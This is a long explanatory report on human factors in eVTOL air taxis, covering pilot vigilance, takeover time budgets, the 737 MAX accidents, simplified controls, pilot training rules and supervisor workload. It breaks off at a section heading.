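A pilot can prevent a crash only by noticing the problem and responding before the aircraft is beyond recovery. The classic account of why automation makes this harder is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

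An operator who takes over probably faces a faulty process that needs unusual actions. This requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator has had less practice because the automation normally does the work. Bainbridge argued that the human contribution may matter more as automation improves, and that designers have to plan for it.

### How monitoring weakens attention and skill

A person who mostly monitors loses attention first. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Sato and colleagues describe two explanations for this vigilance decrement: sustained watching uses up attention, or the mind wanders to something more interesting. Rest would help in the first case, and having more to do would help in the second.

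An air taxi pilot who makes many short flights a day may recover some attention between flights, while seating passengers and checking belts. Nobody appears to have tested this with air taxi pilots.

Over-reliance is a separate problem, because even an alert person may not check the automation. In a 1993 flight simulation that Sato and colleagues describe, participants became complacent when the automation was consistently reliable. In a 2007 experiment, people performed worst the first time the automation failed and better on later failures, perhaps because they had learned to trust it less. This is a problem for air taxi pilots, who may encounter a given failure only once in a career. For the same reason, simulator tests that repeat the same failure can overstate how well pilots would handle it in flight.

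A pilot who has not been making decisions also has less situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on minimal information. Endsley and Kaber found a similar problem in a 1999 laboratory experiment in which people and software shared the task of eliminating targets on a screen. More automation improved performance while it was working, but after it failed, people recovered more slowly if the level of automation had been intermediate or high than if it had been low.

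Manual skills also fade. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators overshot and corrected repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like a beginner, which makes it hard to tell whether a problem comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

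This loss should be smaller in an air taxi with indirect flight control, because the computers keep the aircraft steady even when the pilot steers. Decision skills are a greater concern. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and a pilot whose automation chooses every route gets little practice at choosing one when a battery is failing. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had learned their skills as manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Joby's first air taxi pilots will be fully qualified commercial pilots, so early results may be better than those of pilots who have only flown automated aircraft.

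### The time budget for a takeover

Research on automated cars separates the time a driver needs to take over from the time the situation allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, calls them the takeover time and the time budget, and relates both to how well the takeover goes. For an aircraft, the takeover is in time only if:

notice + understand + decide + act + aircraft response < time available

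A person on the ground needs more time to take over because of the delay in the command link. The first three steps happen in the pilot's head, so nobody can time them separately. *Pilot Intervention Times in Helicopter Emergencies* (Chappelow and Smith, 1999) therefore measured them together, as the time from the start of a failure to the pilot's first control movement, which it calls the detection time. It also measured how long the pilot took to complete the movement.

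The trials used simulators of three large helicopters: the Chinook, the S-61N and the Super Puma. In most trials, instructors triggered failures during ordinary training sessions, and the pilots did not know they were in an experiment. Pilots had to respond to a loss of power or of the tail rotor by lowering the collective lever, which reduces the lift of the rotor blades. In separate S-61N trials, a fault in the automatic flight control system pitched the nose up.

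Their results give approximate values for most of the budget:

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Notice, understand and decide, when the fault disturbs something the pilot is actively controlling | 0.4 seconds |
| Notice, understand and decide, in other cases | 0.9 to 2.2 seconds |
| Act, by completing the control movement | 1.2 to 2.7 seconds |
| Aircraft response, from the first control movement until the nose stops rising | About 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, overlapping with the control movement |

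Chappelow and Smith also recorded how quickly each emergency became unrecoverable if the pilot did nothing. The last column of the table below gives the time within which 90% of pilots had finished responding.

| Emergency | Unrecoverable after | First control movement, average | Response complete, average | Response complete, 90% of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook, total power failure | 3.8 s | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 4.4 s |
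| Super Puma, total power failure | 5.4 s | 2.2 s | 4.1 s | 4.7 s |
| S-61N, total power failure | 10.0 s | 1.7 s | 3.3 s | 5.7 s |
| Super Puma, tail rotor control failure | 1.5 s | 0.9 s | 2.6 s | 4.7 s |

A pilot who has lowered the lever halfway has already slowed the loss of rotor speed and gained time, so these columns don't show a simple pass or fail. Even so, the average pilot in the Super Puma started responding to the tail rotor failure only about 0.6 seconds before the helicopter would have been lost if the pilot had done nothing. FlightGlobal reported a similar figure from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, which gave pilots about two seconds to identify a tail rotor failure and react.

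Some pilots also struggled in ways the averages don't show. Of 30 Chinook power failures with a recorded outcome, 26 ended in recovery and four in a crash. One of the four pilots who crashed reacted in good time but let the helicopter get into an unusual position. The other three noticed the failure about as quickly as everyone else, but they hesitated or moved the lever back the wrong way instead of lowering it in one quick movement, as most pilots did.

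Startle might explain this pattern, because a sudden, alarming event can interrupt a person's thinking or provoke a hasty action that then has to be undone. Chappelow and Smith did not test for startle, but the trials do show that noticing a failure quickly is not enough.

Four crashes in 30 is also much higher than the failure rate of one in 100 that Aerofugia's engineers assumed for a pilot whose automation fails. The comparison is rough, because the emergencies differ and 30 is a small number. But the Chinook pilots had to make only one well-practised movement, whereas Aerofugia's pilot would have to identify which of eight motors had failed, switch it off and steady the aircraft.

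Helicopter certification assumed that pilots react faster than these did. Chappelow and Smith's paper reports that the rules allowed pilots one second to make their first movement after an engine failure in cruise, and that manufacturers typically used 0.3 seconds for other phases of flight. Chappelow and Smith recommended allowing up to three seconds for the first movement and about six for the whole response, unless the fault disturbs something the pilot is already controlling closely. Those allowances would still be too short for the slowest tenth of pilots. The UK regulator agreed that the one-second delay was inconsistent with the evidence. Fifteen years later, according to AIN's *EASA Mulls Increasing Minimum Available Time* (2014), certification still relied on one second and 0.3 seconds.

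### How much time an air taxi might allow

Light helicopters can allow less time than the 1.0 to 1.5 seconds that *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* cites for some low-altitude power failures. According to AIN, a study of four single-engine models by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR found that a pilot has 0.5 to 1.2 seconds to respond if the engine fails in a hover. Pilots actually take two to three seconds. The study concluded that in most cases a helicopter is unlikely to recover from a complete power loss in a hover.

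An air taxi with many motors should almost never lose all its lift at once. If it did while hovering at 30 meters, gravity would set a limit on the time available. Ignoring air resistance, the time to fall a height h is:

t = √(2h/g) = √(60/9.81) ≈ 2.5 seconds

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The aircraft would hit the ground at about 24 meters per second, or 87 kilometers per hour. A useful response has to come well before impact, while the aircraft still has room to stop falling. If a backup system could restore thrust equal to one and a half times the aircraft's weight, it would have to do so within about 1.4 seconds for the aircraft to stop by ground level. By then the aircraft would have fallen 10 meters, and it would need the remaining 20 to stop.

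A partial loss of lift gives the pilot more time. If the rotors still supplied 80% of the lift needed, the aircraft would take about 5.5 seconds to reach the ground from 30 meters. That is still less than the six seconds that Chappelow and Smith recommend allowing for the pilot's response alone, although the aircraft would hit the ground less hard than after a total loss of lift.

The helicopter figures for human reactions apply to air taxis better than those for the aircraft themselves. Most eVTOL aircraft cannot autorotate as a helicopter does, and their computers can shift the load to other motors within a fraction of a second, but a pilot's eyes, ears and judgment work much the same way in either cockpit. The measured times are probably too short for a pilot who mostly monitors, because the recommended allowances assume that the pilot's hands are on the controls, and people are more alert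 in a simulator training session than on an ordinary working day.

Distraction can lengthen the times further, at least for some pilots. On some Super Puma flights, the instructor introduced a minor electrical failure just before the loss of power. The average detection time barely changed, but the time within which 90% of pilots reacted rose from 3.0 to 4.8 seconds, which suggests that the distraction seriously delayed a few of them.

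Automated cars usually give their drivers more warning. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which participants worked on a memory task until the car asked them to take over, seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The software recognized the problem for them, and a car can also stop. An air taxi can give a similar warning of a slow problem, such as a battery draining faster than planned, but not of a sudden loss of lift near the ground.

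Bainbridge argued that if a failure becomes serious within a few seconds, the machine must respond reliably by itself. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Her example was a nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft", since aircraft usually allow their crews more time. An air taxi above a rooftop is closer to the reactor because its pilot has little time to respond. The evidence supports leaving to automation any failure that becomes unrecoverable in less than about six seconds. It also supports caution about relying on a pilot who has only been watching to handle somewhat slower failures.

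### The delay for a person on the ground

A ground supervisor's response is delayed by the time it takes data to travel from the aircraft and a command to travel back. The minimum delay depends on the route. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, which orbits about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, travels at least 72,000 kilometers, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The data and the command each make that trip, so the total is about half a second, plus time for encoding, encryption and any waiting in the network. A direct radio link or a satellite in low orbit can reduce the travel time to a few hundredths of a second.

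A half-second delay would use up a third to a half of the time if the supervisor had only 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to act, but it would matter little if the supervisor had several minutes to choose another landing site. In a fast emergency, the supervisor's own response time is a greater handicap. Judging by the trials of helicopter pilots, it would average two to four seconds even without the delay. A supervisor also lacks the sound and motion that may alert a pilot on board, and may first have to work out which of several aircraft has the problem.

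This supports Wisk's automatic emergency landings, but it is a weak argument for moving the person on board. Even without the link delay, a person who needs two seconds to react would be too late when only one second is available.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed about assumed responses

Two airliner accidents show that pilots can have minutes to respond and still not do what the designers expected. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what Boeing had expected the pilots to do.

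The 737 MAX's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

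On both flights, the sensor on the captain's side falsely read higher than the one on the other side, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one. The Lion Air crew countered a 10-second automatic nose-down movement, and another followed about five seconds after they finished. Later, more than 20 such movements occurred in six minutes. The crew countered each one until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

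The Ethiopian crew identified the switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer and apparently used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder showed brief electrical adjustments to the stabilizer, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

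Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it at once and follow the existing procedure, which included cutting power to the stabilizer motor. The FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing therefore classified the failure as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and had to meet only the safety requirements for that class.

When Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, it reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. According to research the NTSB cites, competing alerts can narrow a person's attention and lead to late or badly prioritized responses. The NTSB compares the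 accidents with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognize that their airspeed sensors had become blocked.

MCAS could also cause mode confusion, in which a pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing or which conditions turn it on and off. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted. During the accident flight, the Lion Air crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the automatic movements resumed after they retracted them. A crew unaware of this connection had no reason to leave the flaps extended.

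Air taxi pilots could also be mistaken about which automated mode is on. NASA researchers have proposed an automatic hover mode to help with the difficult change from wing-borne to vertical flight. Neogi and colleagues describe several ways it could work, such as switching on by itself below a certain ground speed or slowing the aircraft to a hover point, and note that some versions might need frequent monitoring. A pilot who wrongly believed the mode was on might let the aircraft drift toward a building. In *The Role of Resilience in Advanced Air Mobility*, Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) also warn that mode confusion becomes more likely when supervisors cannot see how the automation works, though they base this on earlier research and not on an experiment of their own.

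The 737 MAX accidents are weak evidence about vigilance, because the pilots were flying by hand when MCAS activated. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault and landed safely. The captain cut power to the stabilizer trim, restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again for the rest of the flight. A crew could therefore handle such a failure, but the accidents show that one crew's success is a poor basis for assuming that every crew will succeed.

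This applies even more to air taxis, where a single pilot must diagnose a failure alone and in less time. The NTSB asked the FAA to require that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure might produce when they rely on pilots to respond promptly. It also wanted better methods for checking such assumptions. Neogi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an industry committee had begun to draft guidance, but no well-established document yet described how to validate the expected responses.

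### A simulated delivery team with one bad battery

Monitoring can fail even without boredom or surprise. Neogi and colleagues describe how Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University used a computer to simulate a service that delivers cookies by small drone. In the simulation, several agents (people or machines with tasks to perform) operated five electric aircraft on 30 missions, with 60 flights in one day. One aircraft had a degraded battery. If no agent detected this, the aircraft would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

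The researchers varied how the team divided information, when its members checked on one another, and whether monitoring was basic, full or extended. They compared how often each arrangement detected the battery and how often it raised a false alarm. No arrangement was perfect, and accuracy depended heavily on who had which information and when they checked.

More monitoring also added to the agents' workload and required them to exchange more data. When they became busy, they postponed monitoring, sometimes until it was too late to help. Postponing an ordinary task usually has an immediate consequence, but a skipped battery check goes unnoticed if the battery turns out to be fine.

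The simulation included no human participants, and Neogi and colleagues give no detection rates, so it cannot predict how often a real supervisor would miss a battery problem. But it shows that even an alert, conscientious supervisor can miss the warning if the battery data arrive too late or the check is due while the supervisor is handling a diversion. Airlines protect monitoring by making it an explicit duty of the crew, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation might need an equivalent.

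### Giving the person something to do

At a conference in 2026, Pritchett said that "human operators are poor monitors", citing a 1951 report by the US National Research Council, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). Neogi and colleagues argue that the report only calls people poor *passive* monitors, and that part of the weakness comes from badly designed tasks and displays rather than a fixed limit of the mind. The two views differ less than they seem to, since Pritchett was complaining about having to "just sit and stare".

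The helicopter trials support the narrower reading. Pilots reacted in 0.4 seconds on average when the automatic flight control system pitched the nose up in a hover, which they were controlling closely. They took 1.6 seconds after the same fault in cruise, even though the hover test always came first and gave them more reason to expect a fault. However, according to Bainbridge, people who control a process by hand notice changes in the quantities they are using but may be no better than people who only monitor at noticing changes in the others. A pilot who is steering may therefore still overlook a change in the battery.

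Bainbridge considered alarms essential for rare events, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails, and too many flashing lights can confuse more than they help. Chappelow and Smith found no major advantage from the Super Puma's low-rotor-speed warning. They suspected that pilots were reacting to the changing noise of the machinery, and suggested warnings that imitate or amplify such sounds. Electric motors sound different from turbine engines, so air taxi designers would have to find out which sounds pilots recognize. Jump and other researchers have been using a simulator at the University of Liverpool to develop and test a different kind of cue, meant to help helicopter pilots time the steps of an autorotation.

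Fewer false alarms would also make real ones easier to take seriously. In work that Neogi and colleagues review, a team led by Collins Aerospace built software that learned when a pilot wanted to be warned about conflicting position sensors during an eVTOL landing. It produced fewer false alarms when it learned separate thresholds for different phases of flight. The researchers trained it on scripted responses, so the result provides little evidence about how quickly real pilots would react.

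Experiments in which people share the work with automation are more encouraging. In one that Sato and colleagues describe, participants who could switch the automation on and off handled several tasks better than those with a fixed arrangement. In another, participants flew better in a simulator when they had displays designed to improve situation awareness. Endsley and Kaber found that people understood the situation better when they and the automation made decisions jointly. This gives some support to Aerofugia's plan to have the pilot approve routes and landing sites, although none of these experiments involved an air taxi.

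Giving people more to do can also make them perform worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid reduced overall performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. She also observed that people can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are. A button that the pilot must press every few minutes might therefore reveal that the pilot had collapsed, but it would not show that an awake pilot was paying attention.

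Pritchett wants automation that detects when it is approaching its limits and alerts the person in good time. This would remove much of the need to monitor it constantly. It would help with gradual problems, such as worsening weather, but not with faults the software fails to detect, which were the main reason for keeping a person involved.

Regular practice is the standard remedy for fading skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, and Pritchett notes that an FAA safety alert encourages pilots to fly by hand more often. In an air taxi, flying by hand still means sending commands through the computers, so it would maintain pilots' judgment about speed and approach better than their ability to deal with a failed system. They would have to practise failures in a simulator, including combinations they have not seen before, because rehearsing a fixed list would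 prepare them only for the faults on it. Reliable automation makes this practice more necessary because it gives pilots fewer chances to learn on the job. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training.

Manufacturers could test takeovers much as Chappelow and Smith did, by introducing failures without warning. To represent an air taxi pilot's working day, they should introduce the failure after hours of uneventful simulated flights, with every alarm the real fault would set off. They should count each pilot's first attempt separately from later ones. A manufacturer that relied on the pilot to succeed 99 times in 100 would need to test several hundred pilots to confirm that rate. This is expensive but feasible for the few failures where the pilot's response determines whether the aircraft survives.

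## Whether simpler controls allow less pilot training

Practising for rare failures adds to a pilot's training, but developers hope to save time on handling skills because computers already do most of the handling. The industry calls this idea simplified vehicle operations. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), which represents makers of smaller aircraft, defines it as using automation and good human-factors design to reduce "the quantity of trained skills and knowledge" that a pilot needs for the required level of safety (Head, 2020, *Stick and rudder not required*).

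Simpler controls justify less training only if pilots with less training are just as safe, which is a stricter test than ease of use. The possible savings are large. Robin Riedel of the consulting firm McKinsey said in a 2020 webinar that a commercial pilot course probably takes two years and costs $80,000 to $150,000.

Head explains why easier handling has not shortened training much so far. In most existing aircraft, control returns to the pilot when automation fails. The pilot therefore needs all the old flying skills, plus enough knowledge of the automation to work out what went wrong.

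### One stick movement in every phase of flight

In a conventional airplane, pulling back on the stick raises the nose. Whether the airplane then climbs depends on its speed and power, and at low speed it may stall instead. A helicopter climbs when the pilot raises the collective, but the extra torque tends to turn the fuselage, so the pilot must correct with the pedals.

Indirect flight control lets designers give the pilot one control movement for each desired result, which is called unified control. If the pilot commands a climb in a hover, the computers increase the lifting rotors' thrust. In cruise, they raise the nose with the elevator and add forward thrust. Joby's chief test pilot, Justin Paines, earlier helped develop unified control for the F-35B fighter. Even journalists who were not pilots learned to use it fairly quickly in a simulator.

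Designers still have to choose which movement does what. Researchers at Auburn University built two simulators of the same winged eVTOL aircraft, one with sticks arranged to suit airplane pilots and one to suit helicopter pilots:

| Pilot's aim | Conventional airplane | Conventional helicopter | Auburn, airplane style | Auburn, helicopter style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Power and nose angle together | Collective, with pedal corrections | Right stick forward or back | Left stick up or down |
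| Change speed | Power and nose angle together | Cyclic, with collective corrections | Left stick forward or back | Right stick forward or back |
| Turn in cruise | Stick or wheel sideways, with rudder | Cyclic sideways | Right stick sideways | Right stick sideways |
| Turn on the spot | Not possible | Pedals | Twist right stick | Left stick sideways |

The aircraft's response still changes with speed in some cases. With the airplane-style sticks, moving the right stick sideways in a hover commands a sideways speed, but in cruise it commands a rate of roll. Between 40 and 50 knots, the computers blend the two:

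bank angle = ζ × (angle for hover) + (1 − ζ) × (angle for cruise)

The hover rule's weight in the bank command, ζ, falls steadily from 1 at 40 knots to 0 at 50, as the cruise rule takes over. If the hover rule gives a bank of 4 degrees and the cruise rule gives 12, the computers command 8 degrees at 45 knots. The speed control changes between 25 and 35 knots and the climb control between 140 and 150, so the pilot passes through several changes as the aircraft accelerates.

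### Auburn's comparison of two control layouts

In *Piloted Simulation Based Assessment of Simplified Vehicle Operations for Urban Air Mobility*, Chakraborty describes an FAA-funded project in which 21 people flew both simulators. Five were flight instructors, nine were other pilots or student pilots, and seven had a driver's license but no pilot training. None had flown helicopters. They could watch instructional videos beforehand and heard a recorded explanation before each task.

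After each of five hovering tasks, they answered questions that placed the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how hard an aircraft is to control. A score of 1 to 3 means the handling is satisfactory. A score of 7 or more means the workload was too high to do the task adequately, or worse. Chakraborty gives percentages, which convert to these numbers of people:

| Task | Satisfactory, airplane style | Satisfactory, helicopter style | 7 or more, airplane style | 7 or more, helicopter style |
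|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb 25 feet, hover, descend | 12 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn on the spot | 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide 400 feet sideways and back | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 or 6 |
| Circle a pole while facing it | 14 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Move diagonally to a target and hover | 13 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The uncertain entry comes from a slip in the published percentages, which add up to 104.7% for that task.

Neither layout was better at everything, largely because people moved a stick in unintended directions. With the airplane-style sticks, some participants also nudged the stick forward or back when they pushed it sideways, which made the aircraft climb or descend. Some did the same with the helicopter-style sticks when they turned on the spot. Sideways slides were harder to stop in the helicopter-style simulator, where the stick controlled bank angle instead of speed.

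Participants also flew a complete trip with a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Several found it difficult to slow down and descend at the same time, as air taxis normally do when landing. Some airplane pilots were confused by having to move the right stick forward and back to control speed.

Chakraborty concludes that all three groups, including the non-pilots, could perform the tasks with relatively little instruction or practice. This is good evidence that beginners can learn basic handling quickly, but much weaker evidence about the training a commercial pilot needs, because the air was calm, visibility was good and nothing failed. The scores also combine pilots with non-pilots and are based on people's own impressions, and someone who has never flown may not recognize an unsafe approach.

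### NASA's studies of approaches and landings

NASA used more experienced pilots and harder conditions in its first Automation Enabled Pilot study, which Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of Novel eVTOL Aircraft Automation Concepts*. In February 2022, six test pilots made 102 runs in a large motion simulator. They tried three control schemes on a precision hover, a heliport approach and an abandoned takeoff, both in calm air and in a 17-knot wind.

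In the least automated scheme, the pilot used both hands to command speed, direction and flight path. In the intermediate scheme, the pilot could control movement over the ground in a hover with one hand. In the most automated scheme, the pilot moved a target point over the ground and the aircraft flew to it. All three had a hover mode that controlled speed relative to the ground, and in this mode a crosswind made little difference to the precision hover. Nearly all the pilots met the stricter performance standard on the early part of the approach, whichever scheme they used.

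The most automated scheme caused new problems in the hover. The extra layer of computation made the aircraft slow to respond, so pilots overshot the target and then overcorrected, a back-and-forth motion called a pilot-induced oscillation. Performance was adequate only with a map that predicted where the aircraft would stop, but a pilot watching the map is not looking outside for hazards such as cranes or other aircraft.

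Wind caused more serious trouble in the transition to slow flight. An aircraft in a crosswind can fly with its nose pointed partly into the wind, but the pilots had to straighten it before landing, and some lost control of its heading while doing so. One pilot who met the stricter standard said he wasn't sure how he had done it and doubted he could repeat it. In the abandoned takeoffs, pilots who held a sideways input to keep the nose straight found the aircraft turning as it slowed, because the same input had begun to command a rate of turn.

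Much of this was because the simulated aircraft's lifting rotors responded slowly. The researchers had also chosen maneuvers that would expose weaknesses. Feary and colleagues found that in wind, more automation could not make up for the aircraft's physical limits. Simpler controls therefore reduce training only if the aircraft has enough control power to do what the pilot commands.

The second study, *An Examination of Powered-Lift Aircraft Operations in Urban Areas* by Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues, came closer to ordinary operations. Eleven airplane pilots, eight of them also experienced in helicopters, were each scheduled to fly 45 approaches. Of the eleven, eight worked for regulators and three for eVTOL companies. They had one day of training and a 30-minute familiarization session in the motion simulator.

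This time NASA varied how much the automation helped pilots come to a hover. At the lowest level, once the aircraft had slowed below 10 knots, the automation held its height and heading and brought it to a stop when the pilot made no inputs. Gusts could still make it drift. The next level also slowed the aircraft automatically during the approach and showed where it was likely to stop. At the highest level, the pilot chose a point on the ground, and the automation adjusted the braking to stop there. The planned deceleration was 2.5 knots per second, which brings an aircraft from 70 knots to a hover in 28 seconds. Feary and colleagues call this aggressive by current standards.

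Pilots found the approaches easy to fly with the flight director and had no difficulty with low cloud or poor visibility. They all considered the training adequate for the study, but some with little experience of vertical flight found the test runs more challenging. Some checked a display before a run to remind themselves how the selected level of automation would behave. They also had trouble judging their distance from other aircraft in the air.

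Most of the pilots thought the controls and displays could be acceptable for flight tests but were not ready for live flights with operational pilots. The researchers published these findings before they had finished analyzing the data, and the time limits were deliberately strict. Even so, one day was enough to teach experienced pilots the controls but, according to Feary and colleagues, too short for them to overcome habits from other aircraft.

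### Simpler control or a simpler operation

In *Automation Enabled Pilot (AEP) Series*, NASA researchers Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues object to the industry's term "simplified vehicle operations", writing that it is really "Simplified Vehicle Control". They note that the industry's term implies less training, although there is no consensus yet on how eVTOL aircraft will operate.

The distinction matters most when a flight does not go as planned. Suppose fog is moving toward the destination, another aircraft is slow to leave the pad, and a motor is overheating. A stick that makes it easy to climb or turn doesn't help the pilot decide whether to wait, divert or land at once. Batteries leave little time to decide. According to Aerospace America, the FAA's final powered-lift rule cut the energy reserve for flights in good weather to 20 minutes from the proposed 30. The shorter reserve applies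 only to aircraft that can land vertically anywhere along their route.

Advocates had accepted much of this point by 2020. GAMA divides a pilot's work into 13 skill categories, including aircraft handling, navigation and decision making, and proposes training the pilot only in those that remain the pilot's responsibility. For each of the others, the manufacturer would have to show that the automation is more reliable than a comparable pilot. David Sizoo, an FAA test pilot, similarly argued that the licensing test shouldn't require pilots to demonstrate functions that the aircraft performs for them.

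Carl Dietrich, who chaired GAMA's committee on the subject, told the same webinar that pilots lose control about once every 100,000 hours and that the rate has not improved meaningfully. He wants computers to make loss of control impossible. Paines argued that existing technology can keep a pilot from hitting the ground or a building or running out of charge, even after failures. He sees the danger in partial automation, which protects the pilot only some of the time.

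This answer is sound in principle because it links each cut in training to a proven function of the aircraft. Dietrich admits that it is expensive. Manufacturers have usually let automation switch off and leave the flying to the pilot because backup systems cost more. The answer also supports a narrower cut in training than the name suggests. GAMA itself considers people better than machines at decision making, so training in decision making would have to stay.

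*Enhancing Safety and Workload Management in eVTOL Cockpits* (Alomar and Shafqat, 2026) reports on a survey with 50 responses, including 20 from pilots and 13 from aerospace engineers, and interviews with four experts. Survey respondents expected keeping track of the situation without a copilot to be the greatest challenge, which agrees with NASA's view that handling is not the main difficulty. They preferred a mixture of touchscreens and physical controls, and rated their comfort with an AI copilot at about 4 out of 5.

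The survey can't show how much training pilots need. Alomar and Shafqat recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and asked about their expectations, not their performance. Some of the statistics also conflict. The correlation of about 0.45 between familiarity with eVTOL aircraft and comfort with AI would explain about 20% of the differences between respondents, but a model that relies almost entirely on familiarity supposedly explains 69%.

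### What regulators require

The 2024 rule gives little credit for simpler controls. The FAA reduced the time a commercial pilot must spend as pilot in command of a powered-lift aircraft from 50 hours to 35, up to 15 of which can be in an advanced simulator. The reduction does not depend on how easy the aircraft is to fly. Most of the rule's alternative routes are open only to people who already have a commercial license and an instrument rating for another kind of aircraft, such as an airplane or helicopter. Air taxi pilots also need an instrument rating for powered-lift aircraft, even if they fly only in good weather.

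The FAA requires a separate type rating for each model partly because the controls are novel. This is sensible, because moving the right stick forward or back changes height in one of Auburn's two layouts and speed in the other. A pilot who switched between them might make a dangerous mistake near the ground.

Manufacturers can avoid building a training version with two sets of controls in three ways:

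- The student and instructor share one set, provided the instructor can reach it and intervene immediately.
- The student trains in an advanced simulator and flies solo, then takes the test in the simulator and completes a shortened period of operating experience in the aircraft.
- The FAA approves another method after new technology has proved itself.

These options change how pilots train, but not on the grounds that simpler controls require less skill. The closest provision to that lets examiners waive a test task that the aircraft cannot perform. This might help if the computers prevent a stall, for example. But a pilot must train for the waived task before serving as second in command of an aircraft that can perform it.

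GAMA (2023) questioned the cost of the proposed 50 hours and asked the FAA to recognize what each certified aircraft can do. According to FLYING's *GAMA and Other Industry Groups Cast Shade on FAA*, several organizations opposed hours-based training and the requirement for a separate commercial certificate before the type rating. In response to objections about type ratings, the FAA said that no powered-lift aircraft had enough operating experience to justify another approach.

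The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) points out that companies can petition for an exemption if new training technology proves equally safe. It adds that simulators are not yet good enough to justify a shorter course. The FAA (2026) has since published a research report that recommends rules for remotely piloted powered-lift aircraft at two levels of automation, but these rules are not binding.

The European Union's 2024 rules also start from conventional licenses. A commercial airplane or helicopter pilot adds a type rating for the particular eVTOL model. The manufacturer proposes a minimum syllabus for that rating, and EASA approves it. Simpler controls could therefore shorten the type-rating course, but pilots would still need a conventional license first.

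The temporary American rule lasts ten years. Congress has told the FAA to set up a committee on permanent rules within three years of issuing the first commercial operating certificate for powered-lift aircraft. That committee will need better evidence on training than existing simulator studies provide.

### A trial of shorter training

A useful trial would separate practice in handling from practice in judgment. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to three courses for the same air taxi:

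| Course | Handling practice | Training in weather, traffic, energy and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Full |
| Less handling | Half | Full |
| Less of both | Half | Half |

Examiners who did not know which course a pilot had taken would then test everyone on complete simulated flights. The flights should include gusts, conflicting traffic, a closed landing pad, a battery draining too fast and the loss of the hover aid. A second test six months later would show whether pilots soon forget skills they learned quickly. Pilots who passed both tests could move on to supervised flights in the real aircraft, since it may be harder to control than the simulator.

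The trial would have to be much larger than the studies so far. Suppose 5% of fully trained pilots fail the test, and regulators want to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more after a shorter course. If the shorter course is in fact just as good, the number of pilots needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing it is roughly:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 235

Using 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly accepting a worse course to 5%, and 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance. Three groups would need about 700 people in total, while the Auburn study and NASA's two studies had 38 combined.

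If pilots with less handling practice did as well as fully trained pilots, while those with less handling practice and less of the other training did worse, regulators could cut the handling hours and keep the rest of the training. The result would apply only to the aircraft model tested. Retraining some of the same pilots on a different stick layout would show how much of the saved training time they lose when they change aircraft.

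## How many aircraft one ground supervisor can oversee

Wisk plans to start with three aircraft per supervisor, and its savings on labor depend on that number. Earlier research gives no agreed limit. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) lists estimates of two, four, five and eight aircraft per person, an experiment with 12 missiles, and a case study of the delivery company Zipline with 24 drones. The numbers vary mainly because the people had different work to do. Someone who directs each aircraft can handle far fewer than someone who only decides whether a fleet should keep flying.

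### Wisk and NASA's simulation with three aircraft

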